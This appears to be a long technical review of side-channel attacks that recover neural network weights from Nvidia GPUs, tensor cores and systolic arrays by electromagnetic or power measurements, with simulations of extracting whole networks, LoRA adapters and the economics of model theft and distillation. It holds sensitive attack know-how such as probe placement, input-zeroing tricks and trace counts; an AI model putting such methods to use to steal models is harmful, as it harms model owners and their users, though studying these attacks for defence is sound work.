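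Researchers disagree on whether tensor cores are systolic. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) calls them systolic and describes both matrices as moving through Nvidia's array, whereas one stays in place in Google's. *A Cross-Domain Matrix Engine for Signal Processing and Deep Neural Net Inference* (2026) treats tensor cores and systolic arrays as separate designs, because a tensor core computes several products at once instead of passing numbers from cell to cell. The Volta measurements fit this second description. Which sums reach a register, and when, matters more to an attacker than whether the design is called systolic.

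### BarraCUDA and the general-purpose cores

*BarraCUDA* describes the earlier attack, which targeted the CUDA cores of two small Nvidia computers for edge devices. The researchers removed the heat sinks and placed an electromagnetic probe between capacitors near each chip. Both computers ran variants of EfficientNet, an image-recognition network, with random weights.

The attacker first varies one weight on an identical device and looks for the moments when the signal changes. To find out the order in which the products are added, the group also disassembled the GPU code generated by TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running neural networks.

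On the older Jetson Nano, the weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers. The GPU added one product at a time to each running total, so the attacker had to test about 35,000 candidates per weight. The group reports extracting 9,564 parameters from two layers, using up to 20 million traces that took 10 days to collect. At the reported rate of six minutes per weight, the calculations would take another 40 days if run sequentially, but they could be split across many computers.

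On the Jetson Orin Nano, the weights were 8-bit integers, and one instruction added four products to the running total. The first layer's greyscale input filled only one of the four places, so this caused no difficulty there. The attack needed 300,000 traces on average and at most 3 million. But in the second layer, each sum depended on four unknown weights, which have about 4.3 billion combinations, and the group stopped there.

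Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access to their devices.

### Finding the right register

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on tensor cores by a group that included four of BarraCUDA's five researchers. They again used a Jetson Orin Nano, but ran its GPU at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz. Their network used 8-bit integer weights and had two convolutional layers, each with 32 kernels of 3 by 3 weights. They attacked the 288 weights in the first layer.

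The Orin Nano's chip has no metal cover under its heat sink, and silicon is transparent to infrared light, so the group could photograph the circuits through the back of the chip. They identified the SMs in the photographs, which narrowed down where to place the probe. Each SM has four sections, each with its own registers and tensor core. The oscilloscope took 20 billion samples per second, or about 22 per clock cycle, more than in TPUXtract but far fewer than in the Texas experiment.

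The attack targets the SM's registers, where the finished results replace older values, rather than the inside of the tensor core, because the group did not know exactly how the core forms its partial sums. The tensor core instruction multiplies a 16 by 16 matrix of inputs by a 16 by 8 matrix of weights, producing 128 results. Each row of the input matrix contains inputs for a different position of the kernel on the image, and each column of the weight matrix belongs to a different kernel.

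In general, each result could depend on 16 weights. The software for this layer loaded only four per kernel, which still left 4.3 billion combinations. Horvath and colleagues set three of the four inputs to zero, so each result depended on one new weight with 256 possible values. To recover all the weights, an attacker probably has to record several sets of traces, leaving a different input non-zero each time.

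The same idea might work on a systolic array if the partial sums inside the grid were too hard to measure. The array has to store its finished dot products, and with a single non-zero input, each would depend on only one weight. As in the GPU attack, this would be practical only in the first layer.

### Predicting the power of a whole warp

BarraCUDA's model predicted the bits flipping in one thread's register and treated everything else as noise. In a tensor core instruction, however, 16 registers receive sums that contain the same weight, each with a different input. The new model predicts the total:

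P = Σ HD(old sum in row i, new sum in row i), for i = 1 to 16,

where HD is the Hamming distance.

Suppose the weight is 3, two rows have the inputs 5 and 7, and both registers start at zero. The new values, 15 and 21, flip four and three bits. The older model would predict 4 for the first register and leave the second register's three flips as noise, while the warp-level model predicts the total of 7.

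If all 128 results cause equally large, independent variations, predicting 16 of them instead of one raises the correlation by a factor of √16, or 4. By the 28/ρ² rule of thumb, the attacker needs a sixteenth as many traces. This ratio is the same however much noise the rest of the chip adds.

But the results are not all independent, because the instruction multiplies each row of inputs by the weights of eight kernels. This resembles the broadcast design of Brosch and colleagues, where CPA failed with about eight units. Horvath and colleagues treat the other kernels as noise and do not discuss why they avoided this problem. The reason may be that the GPU writes the results for different kernels at slightly different times, or that the probe, which sits over one part of an SM, picks up some registers more strongly than others.

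The timing also varied between traces because the GPU does not always run a given warp in the same clock cycle. The group therefore averaged the signal over three to five cycles, which made the leakage clearer.

### Combining several leaks of one weight

A convolutional layer reuses each weight at every position of the kernel, so one trace contains many moments that depend on the same weight. Horvath and colleagues combined two or three of these moments in what they call a higher-order attack.

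Cryptographers use that term for attacks on masking, a defence that splits a secret value into random shares. No share alone reveals anything about the secret, so the attacker has to combine measurements of all of them. The GPU had no masking, and each leak was enough to find the weight, so the leaks were combined to reduce the number of traces needed.

In the example above, the model predicted 7 flipped bits for the first instruction. If a second instruction multiplies the same weight by 1 and 2, it writes 3 and 6 into two empty registers and flips two bits in each, so the combined prediction is 7 + 4 = 11. The attacker adds the two corresponding samples of the trace, squares the sum, and correlates the result with the combined predictions over all traces. The group chose squaring because it worked best in its experiments.

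The benefit of adding a second sample is less obvious than that of the warp-level model, which explains more of a sample the attacker already has, because the second sample brings its own noise. Ignoring the squaring, if the two leaks vary independently, the variance of both the signal and the noise doubles and the SNR stays the same. Adding the samples improves the SNR only if the leaks tend to rise and fall together, for example because both instructions process similar inputs. If the leaks were identical, the signal's variance would quadruple while the noise's would only double.

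The group mentions, but did not test, the alternative of running CPA separately on each leak and then combining the scores. This should help even when the leaks are independent.

### How many traces the attack needed

Horvath and colleagues report extracting all 288 weights of the first layer but did not attempt the second. Every active SM leaked weights, although some did not leak all of them.

| | BarraCUDA, Jetson Nano | BarraCUDA, Orin Nano | Kraken, Orin Nano |
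|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attacked | CUDA cores | CUDA cores | Tensor cores |
| Clock | 920 MHz | 625 MHz | 920 MHz |
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer | 8-bit integer |
| Parameters reported | 9,564 in two layers | 316 in one layer | 288 in one layer |
| Traces needed | up to 20 million | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million | 100,000 or 300,000 on average |

The last entry gives two figures because the paper states that the warp-level attack requires 300,000 traces on average, then in the next sentence that 100,000 are sufficient on average. The paper contrasts this with "millions of traces" for BarraCUDA, but that description fits the Jetson Nano and the worst cases on the Orin Nano. The new attack needed either the same number of traces as BarraCUDA's average for 8-bit weights or a third as many. Its target hardware was more parallel and ran at a higher clock speed,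 so the better model may have made up for harder conditions.

With three leaks combined, the correct value of one weight, the eighth in the first kernel, ranked first after about 10,000 traces. This is the best published example, not an average. The examples with one, two and three leaks came from different SMs, so probe position may explain some of the difference between them. The group considers probe position more important than the number of leaks.

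### Which weights did the attacker already know?

The group does not state whether it calculated the old register sums for its near-field results from its own recovered weights or the true ones. Qaiss and colleagues, three of whom worked on both GPU attacks, describe Kraken as assuming that the previous weights are known. They also write that BarraCUDA used the true earlier weights and inputs for each new weight. When they simulated BarraCUDA's noise level, they recovered about 86% of the first layer's weights correctly.

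Both attacks therefore show that a weight can be found when everything before it is correct, but not that an attacker could work through a layer using only recovered values, some of which may be wrong.

In the tensor core attack, the earlier weights probably also help the attacker tell the eight kernels apart. The kernels receive the same inputs, so if all the registers start at zero, the predicted power consumption for a candidate weight is the same for every kernel. The attacker might then find several correct weights without knowing which kernel each belongs to. Partial sums calculated from the known earlier weights would differ between kernels, so the attacker could match each weight to its kernel.

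### Signals from a language model one metre away

The attacks described so far need a probe almost touching the chip. Horvath and colleagues also tried an antenna on a desktop graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta. They measured from 25 centimetres away with the computer's glass panel removed, and from 100 centimetres away with glass in between.

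The GPU's clock acts somewhat like a radio transmitter at 2,565 MHz, and the data it processes slightly changes the strength of the signal. A radio receiver can extract these changes without recording the full signal. The group's receiver took 4 million samples per second, so about 640 clock cycles passed between samples, far too many to isolate a single register update.

The first experiments tested only whether the signal depended on the data, and did not identify the value of any weight. They used the same kind of fixed-versus-random comparison as Kurian and colleagues. The group found clear differences with 50,000 traces when it varied the inputs, and with 300,000 when it varied a single weight in the first layer. The group could also tell from the recordings how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model had generated.

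To recover values, the group attacked one weight in each of three matrices that the model's first layer uses to process its input. Each result in a register depended on eight weights. Horvath and colleagues assumed the attacker already knew the first seven, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth. They used 4,000 inputs and repeated each 500 times to average out noise, giving 2 million traces at 100 centimetres.

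| Matrix | Wrong candidates ranked above the true weight |
|---|---|
| Query | 0 |
| Key | 4 |
| Value | 11 |

The attack therefore recovered one weight and narrowed the other two to a handful of candidates. A random ranking would place the true weight among the top 12 only about once in 425 times, so these results are good evidence of leakage. But the paper presents them as examples and does not report how many other weights the group tried.

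The attack becomes much harder without the seven known weights. If the attacker could keep the other seven inputs fixed, their combined contribution would be a single unknown 32-bit number. The attacker would have to guess that number together with the eighth weight, testing up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) combinations for every weight.

Even this is unrealistic for a language model, because the model replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, before the first layer. A user can choose the tokens but cannot set individual numbers in the list to zero or hold them constant. The group concludes that an attacker would have to target the separate multiplications inside the tensor cores, which the group has not done even with a probe on the chip. It suggests that fine-tuned adapters, which contain far fewer weights than a whole model, would be a more manageable target,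 but says that exploiting the far-field signal is not yet practical.

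## From a few weights to a whole network

The GPU attacks reached two layers at most, and BarraCUDA used the true values of all earlier weights when attacking the next one. An attacker who wants a working copy has to recover every layer using their own earlier results. According to Méndez Real and Salvador, the early copies that Batina's group rebuilt from microcontroller measurements lost only 0.01% and 0.36% in accuracy, but nobody had yet evaluated the method on larger and deeper networks.

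Qaiss and colleagues did so in November 2026, using noise-free simulations. Each simulated trace contains either the number of flipped bits (the Hamming distance) or the number of ones (the Hamming weight) for every partial sum in the network. If an attack fails under these conditions, better measuring equipment won't make it succeed.

### One weight at a time, one layer at a time

Their main target was a trained network with eight layers and about 550,000 weights. It sorts small colour photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks, and gets 84.45% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection, right. All its numbers are in 16-bit floating-point format. The attacker knows the inputs and the architecture, and proceeds as follows:

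1. For the first weight, the attacker tests every 16-bit value between about −5 and 5, roughly 35,000 candidates. For each candidate, they calculate the partial sum that every picture would produce and predict the leakage. They keep the candidate with the highest correlation.
2. The attacker uses this weight to calculate the partial sums that precede the second multiplication, and then tests all candidates for the second weight. They continue in this way to the end of the kernel and through all the kernels in the layer.
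3. The attacker runs all the pictures through the recovered layer. Its outputs are the inputs to the next layer.
4. The attacker repeats the first three steps for each remaining layer.

A prediction for the fifth layer therefore depends on four recovered layers and on the earlier weights in the same kernel. If any of these is badly wrong, even the correct candidate will predict the wrong leakage. Joud, Moëllic and colleagues (2022), in *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters*, call this a snowball effect. They applied the procedure to five layers on a real microcontroller and recovered all 64 weights with errors below 0.00001. However, they had made up the network for the test, with only positive weights and no biases.

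For comparison, Qaiss and colleagues consider a noise-free attack on the AES cipher that recovers the full key from fewer than ten traces. For the eight-layer network, 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight exactly.

AES passes each byte through a table that turns similar inputs into unrelated outputs, so a key guess that is wrong by one bit quickly produces wrong predictions. A neural network mostly multiplies and adds, so a small error in a weight changes the sum only slightly, and often not at all.

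### Deeper layers see less varied data

To distinguish two candidate weights, the attacker needs inputs for which the weights would produce different leakage. The first layer receives many such inputs because it takes the pixels directly. Later layers receive less varied numbers, since the network reduces thousands of pixel values to one of ten categories. Many of these numbers are zero because the activation function replaces negative totals with zero, and a zero input reveals nothing about the weight it multiplies.

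The choice of pictures affects how much variety is left. With 10,000 traces, random pixels led to more errors than photographs in nearly every layer, and the gap was widest in the deeper ones. Most published attacks use random inputs, as cryptographers do. Qaiss and colleagues instead took most of their pictures from CIFAR-5M, a set of five million images resembling those in CIFAR-10. A real attacker would need many inputs of the kind the network was built for. Those are easy to find for a network that recognises animals but may be hard to find for one that reads medical scans.

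Testing the attack on random weights is also misleading. When the group filled the same architecture with random weights between −5 and 5, the range used in the BarraCUDA experiments, the computed values grew from layer to layer until they exceeded the largest value the 16-bit format can hold. With the smaller random weights that developers use to start training, the values shrank towards zero. In both cases the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onwards, whereas it got much further into the trained network.

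*BarraCUDA* predicts that attacking more layers would not require more traces, because the attack makes no assumptions about a layer's inputs. The simulations contradict this prediction. The attack depends on those inputs being varied.

### When neighbouring weights give the same sum

A 16-bit floating-point number has only 11 significant binary digits, so the gap between neighboring values grows as the values get larger, from about 0.0005 between 0.5 and 1 to about 0.0078 between 8 and 16. The chip rounds the result of every operation to the nearest value it can store.

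Suppose the true weight is 0.5 and the attacker also considers the next larger value, 0.50048828125. The input is 1.

| Running total before | New total for weight 0.5 | Exact new total for the neighbour | Stored new total for the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75048828125 | 0.75048828125 |
| 8 | 8.5 | 8.50048828125 | 8.5 |

With a running total of 0.25, the two candidates lead to different stored values. With a running total of 8, both lead to 8.5 and flip the same bits, so the attacker cannot tell from this trace which candidate is right. If the total were 2,048, where the gap between representable numbers is 2, adding either product would not change it.

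Qaiss and colleagues call such a coincidence a collision and measured how often it happens. The first weight in a kernel has no earlier total, but the multiplication also rounds its result, and this alone makes neighbouring candidates collide for about a quarter of the inputs. The rate is about half for the second weight and keeps rising as the running total grows, approaching 100% for weights late in a long sum.

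Without noise, a single input that separates two candidates is enough to tell which is right. But if 99.9% of inputs collide, only about five traces in 5,000 can help distinguish neighbouring candidates, and even in those, both candidates sometimes produce the same number of bit flips. This probably explains why the second-to-last layer was among the hardest to recover exactly. Each of its neurons adds up 2,048 products, and the layer contains almost half of the network's weights.

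### A working copy from 5,000 traces

Joud and colleagues distinguish between attackers who want fidelity, meaning a clone that gives the same predictions as the original, and those who want only accuracy, meaning a network that does the original's job equally well. For accuracy, the attack on the eight-layer network needed just 5,000 traces. The copy classified the test pictures about as well as the original, although many of its weights were not exactly right.

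This figure applies when the attacker observes how many bits flip. An attacker who instead observed the number of ones in each partial sum needed 20,000 traces, because more candidates look alike.

The copy was less accurate with 6,000 and 7,000 traces than with 5,000, which the group attributed to reversed signs in the last layer. Floating-point formats store the sign in a separate bit. If all the inputs to a neuron are positive or zero and the attacker reverses the sign of every weight, only the sign of each partial sum changes. For example, a transition from 15 to 19 flips the same bits as one from −15 to −19.

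In the last layer, each neuron calculates the score for one category, so a neuron with reversed signs makes the copy consistently wrong about, say, trucks. The attacker can detect this with a few labelled pictures of each category and change the signs back.

Adversarial examples developed on the 5,000-trace copy fooled the original network about as often as those developed on the original itself.

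### Why small errors do little damage

Earlier work had suggested that small errors in the recovered weights would ruin a copied network. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that even minor noise can greatly reduce accuracy. Horváth and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to the weights of trained networks. MobileNet kept an accuracy above 77.80% only if the correlation between the altered and original weights exceeded 0.9994. Horváth and colleagues compared this threshold with the best extraction accuracy reported at the time, 99.75%, and concluded that existing methods could not recover a working MobileNet.

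Qaiss and colleagues looked instead at the errors their own attack made. Many of these come from collisions, so the wrong weight is often close to the right one. The network then removes much of the remaining error. If the correct total is −3 and the copy calculates −3.01, the activation function turns both into zero. Rounding removes other differences. In the simulations, convolutional layers made wrong values more likely, because each output combines many inputs, while activation functions and normalisation (a step that rescales each channel) made them less likely.

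The group also examined whether a small error in one weight affects the recovery of the weights that follow. They changed one weight in a kernel of 576 to its nearest neighbour and compared the resulting partial sums with the correct ones. After a few more additions, the two sums were identical for over 80% of inputs.

As a result, the idea behind chain CPA would help little here. Yoshida and colleagues kept several candidates for the first weight because a wrong choice, such as half the true value, made later weights fit badly. Choosing a floating-point value next to the true one usually does not noticeably worsen the later fits.

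*CSI Neural Network* (2018), an early version of the paper by Batina's group, noted that a failed attack on real-valued weights can still reveal sensitive information.

### Deeper networks and their cost

The group then attacked two common image-recognition networks, again without noise:

| Network | Layers | Weights | Accuracy of the original | Traces for an equally accurate copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
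| Eight-layer network | 8 | 550,000 | 84.45% | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 92.78% | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 92.59% | more than 200,000 |

The number of traces needed seems to depend more on the number of layers than on the number of weights. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, but ResNet-18 needs at least ten times as many traces.

The original attack had to be changed for VGG-11. It looked at only one fixed position of each kernel on the image, and in deep layers the input at that position is sometimes zero in almost every trace. The improved attack calculates the inputs at all positions and, for each weight, uses the position with the most distinct values. With 20,000 traces, it produced a copy as accurate as the original network, which the fixed-position attack failed to do even with 40,000.

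In a fully connected layer, the attacker has no such choice, because each weight has only one input. If that input is zero for every picture, the attacker can't recover the weight. But the weight doesn't affect the network's output for those pictures either, and the copy of VGG-11 reached full accuracy despite many wrong weights in its second-to-last layer.

In both larger networks, all inputs to the deeper layers are positive or zero, so reversed signs can occur throughout. The attacker notices a kernel with the wrong sign one layer later, because the kernel's calculated outputs are wrong, which lowers the correlations for the weights that use them.

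For ResNet-18, the attack with 200,000 traces reached the second-to-last layer and failed there. The computation took about 2,400 GPU-hours, or 300 hours on a server with eight GPUs. Renting a comparable server at 17.274 US dollars an hour would cost about 5,200 dollars. Most of that cost comes from brute-force testing. Eleven million weights with 35,000 candidates each require 385 billion tests, and each test needs 200,000 predictions.

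Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth. In VGG-11, they needed 500 traces to recover the second layer approximately, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. If the number had kept doubling with every layer, the eleventh would have needed about 250,000, yet 20,000 were enough for a working copy. The exact rate of growth is therefore uncertain.

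The other two networks give a rough estimate for ResNet-18. Three additional layers quadrupled the number of traces, from 5,000 to 20,000. At that rate, ten more layers would raise the number to about two million and the computing bill to about 50,000 dollars. The group calls the cost of going further prohibitive, which may be true for a university laboratory but not for a company that wants a competitor's product. The group also considers its methods unlikely to scale to large language models such as GPT-3, which has 96 layers, each more complicated than those in the networks it attacked.

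### Retraining the layers that are missing

An attacker who runs out of traces or money still has the first part of the network. They can tell where the recovered part ends because, in the layer where the attack fails, the best candidate's correlation is hardly higher than those of the other candidates.

Qaiss and colleagues tested how useful such a fragment is to an attacker. They kept the recovered layers, filled the others with random numbers and trained the network on up to 50,000 labelled pictures. For all three networks, the more layers the attacker had recovered, the fewer pictures it took to train the network to within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. Adversarial examples developed on the retrained networks also fooled the original more often when more layers had been recovered.

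The saving is plausible because the early layers of an image-recognition network detect edges and textures, which the later layers need whatever the categories are. However, the retraining images came from CIFAR-10, the dataset used for the original task. An attacker without the developer's private data would have to collect and label similar images, and might save less.

### The effect of noise

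All these figures assume perfect measurements. When the group added random noise to the traces of the eight-layer network, the number of traces rose steeply:

| Standard deviation of the noise, in flipped bits | Traces for a working copy |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 5,000 |
| 4 | about 200,000 |
| 8 | about 400,000 |
| 16 | more than 800,000 |

To find out how noisy a real attack is, the group reproduced BarraCUDA's conditions in the simulation, including random weights and a correct value for every earlier weight. They then raised the noise until the success rate matched the published results. It matched at a standard deviation of 850 flipped bits, where the attack recovered 85.76% of the first layer's weights and 76.39% of the second's.

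They attacked a trained version of the same network, EfficientNet-B0, at the same noise level. The attacker had to rely on their own earlier results. With 12.24 million traces, the attack recovered exactly 33.9% of the first layer's weights and 1.74% of the second's. In the eight-layer network, it recovered 38.3% of the first layer's weights exactly.

Some information about the weights survives the noise. If the number of flipped bits in a 16-bit register typically varies by about two, the right candidate has a correlation of 2/850, or about 0.0024, which is eight times the random error for 12.24 million traces. This is enough to rule out unrelated candidates, but a candidate close to the right one predicts almost the same leakage, so the attacker cannot tell the two apart. The 33.9% counts only exact matches, and some of the other weights may have been close. In the second layer, though,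 so few weights were recovered correctly that the group expects an attack on the complete network to fail.

The estimate of 850 comes from a single earlier experiment on a GPU. The researchers inferred it from success rates because they could not calculate it from the published measurements. The simulated attacker uses only one kernel position for each weight, whereas the first layer of the eight-layer network uses each weight at 1,024 positions for every picture. An attacker who could measure each position separately would get many more observations from the same traces. BarraCUDA suggested something similar but did not test it. A weight-stationary systolic array might suit this approach, because the inputs for successive positions pass one after another through the PE that holds the weight.

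### One 32-bit weight from 171 traces

*Guess My Weight*, published a month earlier, seems to point the other way, since its attack recovered a 32-bit weight exactly from 171 real power traces. The 32-bit format has about 4.3 billion bit patterns, far too many to test one by one against every trace. The attack narrowed them down in three stages:

1. It tested 40,001 values between −2 and 2 in steps of 0.0001, using only the 17 most significant bits of the product of weight and input, and kept the six best.
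2. It searched around each of the six in steps of 0.000001, using 23 bits.
3. It took the best result and tested the 1,024 nearest 32-bit numbers, along with versions of all these values with the opposite sign or multiplied or divided by powers of two. This made 22,550 candidates, which it compared using all 32 bits.

In one run with a true weight of 1.43, the attack ruled out all 1,024 neighbouring values after seven traces. It needed 446 traces to eliminate the strongest incorrect candidates, which were a half, a quarter, a sixteenth and a 256th of the true weight. Yoshida and colleagues had trouble with the same aliases. In floating-point format, halving a number changes only its exponent, the part that gives its order of magnitude.

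In the simulations of whole networks, neighbours were a major obstacle. *Guess My Weight* differs because it describes an attack on the first multiplication, where no running total absorbs a small difference. For first weights, Qaiss and colleagues also found that candidates with a different exponent are hard to separate from the true weight. In at least 98% of cases, the predicted number of ones for the true weight and for the closest such candidate differed by at most one.

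The measurements were also far cleaner. The target was a microcontroller running at 7.37 MHz, which did each multiplication in software over many clock cycles. At one of the five moments the attack used, the noise was only two to three times the effect of a single bit, compared with an estimated 850 times for the GPU. The attack also relied on profiling.

The attack recovered one of the small network's 67 weights. This shows that the 32-bit format alone does not protect a weight, but provides no evidence about how errors would build up over several layers.

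### Would an integer network be easier to copy?

The systolic arrays of Yoshida's and Li's groups used 8-bit integers. Qaiss and colleagues write that integer networks may present fewer difficulties, but leave them to future work because large networks commonly use 16-bit floating-point numbers.

The rounding problem should largely disappear on an integer array, which adds its products exactly in a register wide enough to hold the total. Changing a weight by one therefore always changes the sum unless the input is zero. An integer array also has only 256 candidates instead of 35,000, which would cut the computation for the same number of traces by a factor of more than 100. Some floating-point arrays, such as those in Google's Cloud TPUs, also avoid much of the rounding problem because they keep their totals in 32 bits. In the example above, that would be enough to distinguish 8.5 from 8.50048828125.

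The deeper layers would still have low variety, since this comes from what the network does, not from its number format. Integer errors can also be larger. Yoshida and colleagues' attack returned weights that were a half or a quarter of their true values, a far larger error than a wrong last digit. The damage might still be limited if all of a neuron's weights shrink by the same factor. If they were all halved, for instance, the neuron's calculated output would be half the true one, and the attack on the next layer could compensate by finding a weight twice as large, if that weight fits into 8 bits.

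*Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (Jap, Breier and colleagues, 2024) simulates an attack on an 8-bit version of GoogleNet, an image-recognition network with 6.8 million parameters. The simulation uses 100,000 traces per weight with little noise, and the paper examines what happens when some bits of a register draw more power than others. The original network sorted pictures into 1,000 categories with 62.36% accuracy.

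| Simulated device and attacker's power model | Weights correct | Biases correct | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits draw similar power, attacker counts ones | 80.7% | 29.6% | 61.36% |
| Bits draw very different power, attacker counts ones | 33.5% | 7.6% | 0.10% |
| Bits draw very different power, attacker knows each bit's share | 46.7% | 100% | 59.29% |

In the first case, almost a fifth of the weights were wrong, but the copy lost only one percentage point of accuracy. In the second, the copy did no better than guessing. Jap and colleagues attribute this to the inaccurate power model. The biases may be the more direct cause, because the recovered weights were off by only 1.04 on average, while the biases were off by about 26,000. In the third case, more than half of the weights were wrong but every bias was right, and the copy worked.

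Qaiss and colleagues did not face this problem because they left out the normalisation parameters, which include a constant that the network adds to every value in a channel. Joud and colleagues found such constants hard to recover in floating-point networks too. In simulations, they recovered 96.8% of weights but only 35.8% of biases to within 0.001, probably because a small bias is lost when the chip adds it to a large total.

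The GoogleNet result is encouraging for an attacker, but actually copying the network would be harder. The simulated attack on each weight used random inputs that the attacker knew exactly, and targeted a single product instead of a partial sum. It therefore did not test whether an attacker could recover the weights in every layer when the inputs to later layers are calculated from weights that are partly wrong.

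## What stolen weights are worth, and to whom

Copying ResNet-18 by power analysis would cost far more than training it. Qaiss and colleagues' attempt would have cost about 5,200 dollars in rented computing if completed. Anyone with the labelled pictures can train the same network on one modern GPU in a few hours, for perhaps ten dollars. Since the pictures are public, nobody has a reason to steal this network, and an attack makes sense only if it yields something the attacker can't easily produce.

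### What the owner loses

Stealing the weights spares a thief the cost of training, which is high for the largest models. RAND (2024) cites training costs of 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model, at a cost RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Horvath and colleagues add that many training datasets are private, so even a competitor with the money might be unable to repeat the training.

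The training data for a compact model can cost much more than the computing. If a company pays doctors five dollars per scan to label 100,000 medical scans, the labels cost $500,000, while training a small network on them might cost less than $1,000.

The owner also loses control over how people use the model. It can refuse requests and block customers on its own servers, but not on a thief's. If the model detects fraud, criminals can learn what it misses by testing fake payments on their copy until one passes.

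Knowing the weights also makes adversarial examples easier to make. Suppose a camera raises an alarm when the weighted sum of a neuron with the weights 3, −4 and 2 exceeds a threshold. An attacker who knows the weights can lower the first and third inputs by 0.1 and raise the second by 0.1, which reduces the sum by 0.1 × (3 + 4 + 2) = 0.9. Without the weights, the attacker has to guess which way to change each input, and wrong guesses partly cancel the right ones. In a full network, the attacker uses the weights of all the layers to calculate how each pixel should change.

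*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li et al., 2025) lists inferring sensitive data as another use of extracted models. Membership inference, for example, tests whether a particular record was in the training data. Networks often give more confident predictions on examples they were trained on, so an unusually confident prediction on one patient's scan suggests that the developer trained the network on that scan. An approximate copy may not preserve such small differences in confidence, even if it is good enough for developing adversarial examples.

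### A camera and a data centre

How exposed the weights are depends on where the model runs. If a company sells a camera containing a network of 10 million weights, about the size of VGG-11, every buyer can open the camera, place a probe on the chip and record traces for weeks while showing it pictures of their choice. An attacker needs weights from every layer to get a working copy, but many of those weights can be slightly wrong.

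A second company runs a large language model in a guarded data centre and sells access over the internet. Its customers choose the inputs but can't get near the chips. Technicians and suppliers can, and perhaps so can intelligence agents who have recruited one of them. The model may occupy a terabyte or more, which would take at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. An attacker would have to measure the power consumption of all of them while they also processed other customers' requests.

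The calculations would be expensive too. At the ResNet-18 attempt's cost per weight, a trillion weights would require about $470 million of computing, more than twice the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra. This estimate is optimistic because that attempt assumed noise-free measurements and still failed.

RAND also considers a case between these two, in which a customer runs a large model on its own premises. The customer has the same physical access as the camera's buyer, but the model is still far too large for any published attack.

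### Would a small adapter be enough?

An attacker may not need all the weights if the owner started from a public model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a specific purpose. The developer leaves an original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is a correction:

W′ = W + B · A.

If W is 2,048 by 2,048, it contains about 4.2 million weights. With a rank of 8, B is 2,048 by 8 and A is 8 by 2,048, so together they contain 32,768 weights, or 128 times fewer. Horvath and colleagues point out that an attacker who has the public model needs to extract only this smaller set.

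Recovering only the LoRA adapters greatly reduces the number of weights to extract, but the attack remains difficult. Llama 3.2 1B, the model in their antenna experiment, has 16 layers and about 1.2 billion weights. Rank-8 adapters for the query and value matrices in every layer would contain about 850,000 weights. That is still more than in Qaiss and colleagues' eight-layer network, and they are spread over twice as many layers. In the simulations, depth mattered more than the number of weights, and LoRA does not reduce depth.

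Developers often add an adapter's correction, B · A, to the public weights W before they deploy the model, so the chip never processes the adapter separately. The attacker then has to find small differences between the deployed and public weights, but CPA often confuses neighbouring values. In principle, the attacker could calculate all of a rank-8 correction from eight suitable rows and eight suitable columns, but errors in those rows and columns would affect all the other entries.

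When a camera maker fine-tunes a public model, the adapter may contain everything worth stealing. A thief can't use an adapter on its own if the base model is secret, because the adapter only adjusts that particular model.

### Cheaper ways to get the model

If the camera maker has not encrypted the weights, an attacker can read them from the storage chip and get an exact copy of the model without measuring power consumption.

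If the weights are encrypted, the decryption key is usually a better target than the weights. A 128-bit AES key has 16 bytes, which CPA can recover one at a time by testing 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses in total. Recovering the key takes far fewer traces than recovering a network, and the attacker can then decrypt every weight exactly.

RAND likewise considers key theft a realistic use of side channels, and cites an attack that extracted decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 of equipment. However, chip designers have decades of experience protecting ciphers against power analysis. Attacking the array makes more sense if the designers have protected the key but not the multiplications.

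A buyer can also query the camera and train a substitute network on its output. Qaiss and colleagues used 50,000 pictures to retrain a partly recovered network, and at 30 pictures a second the camera would label that many in about 28 minutes. The buyer still has to find suitable pictures but doesn't have to pay anyone to label them. The method works poorly if the camera reveals little of its output.

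Researchers have also calculated weights directly from a network's outputs. When a neuron's total rises above zero, it switches on and the slope of the network's output changes. An attacker who finds enough inputs where this happens can work out the neuron's weights. According to Qaiss and colleagues, these attacks need high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and small or simple networks, so they would not work on the 16-bit networks in the simulations.

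Querying large models has recovered only part of their weights. RAND cites researchers who recovered the embedding matrix from several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. The experts RAND interviewed gave opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible on extracting a full model this way.

Distillation avoids the problem by training a new model on the old one's answers, without recovering the original weights. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies described fraudulent accounts and intermediaries that disguised where requests came from. They also wrote that DeepSeek's well-known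 figure of 5.6 million dollars for training left out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the accusations, and the companies did not respond to requests for comment. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that distillation is also common in legitimate research. But there is other evidence that outsiders can collect answers in large numbers. Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Chinese laboratories and its Claude models, through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange cost ten cents, the total would be $1.6 million, before the cost of training the new model. That is about 2% of the reported cost of training GPT-4.

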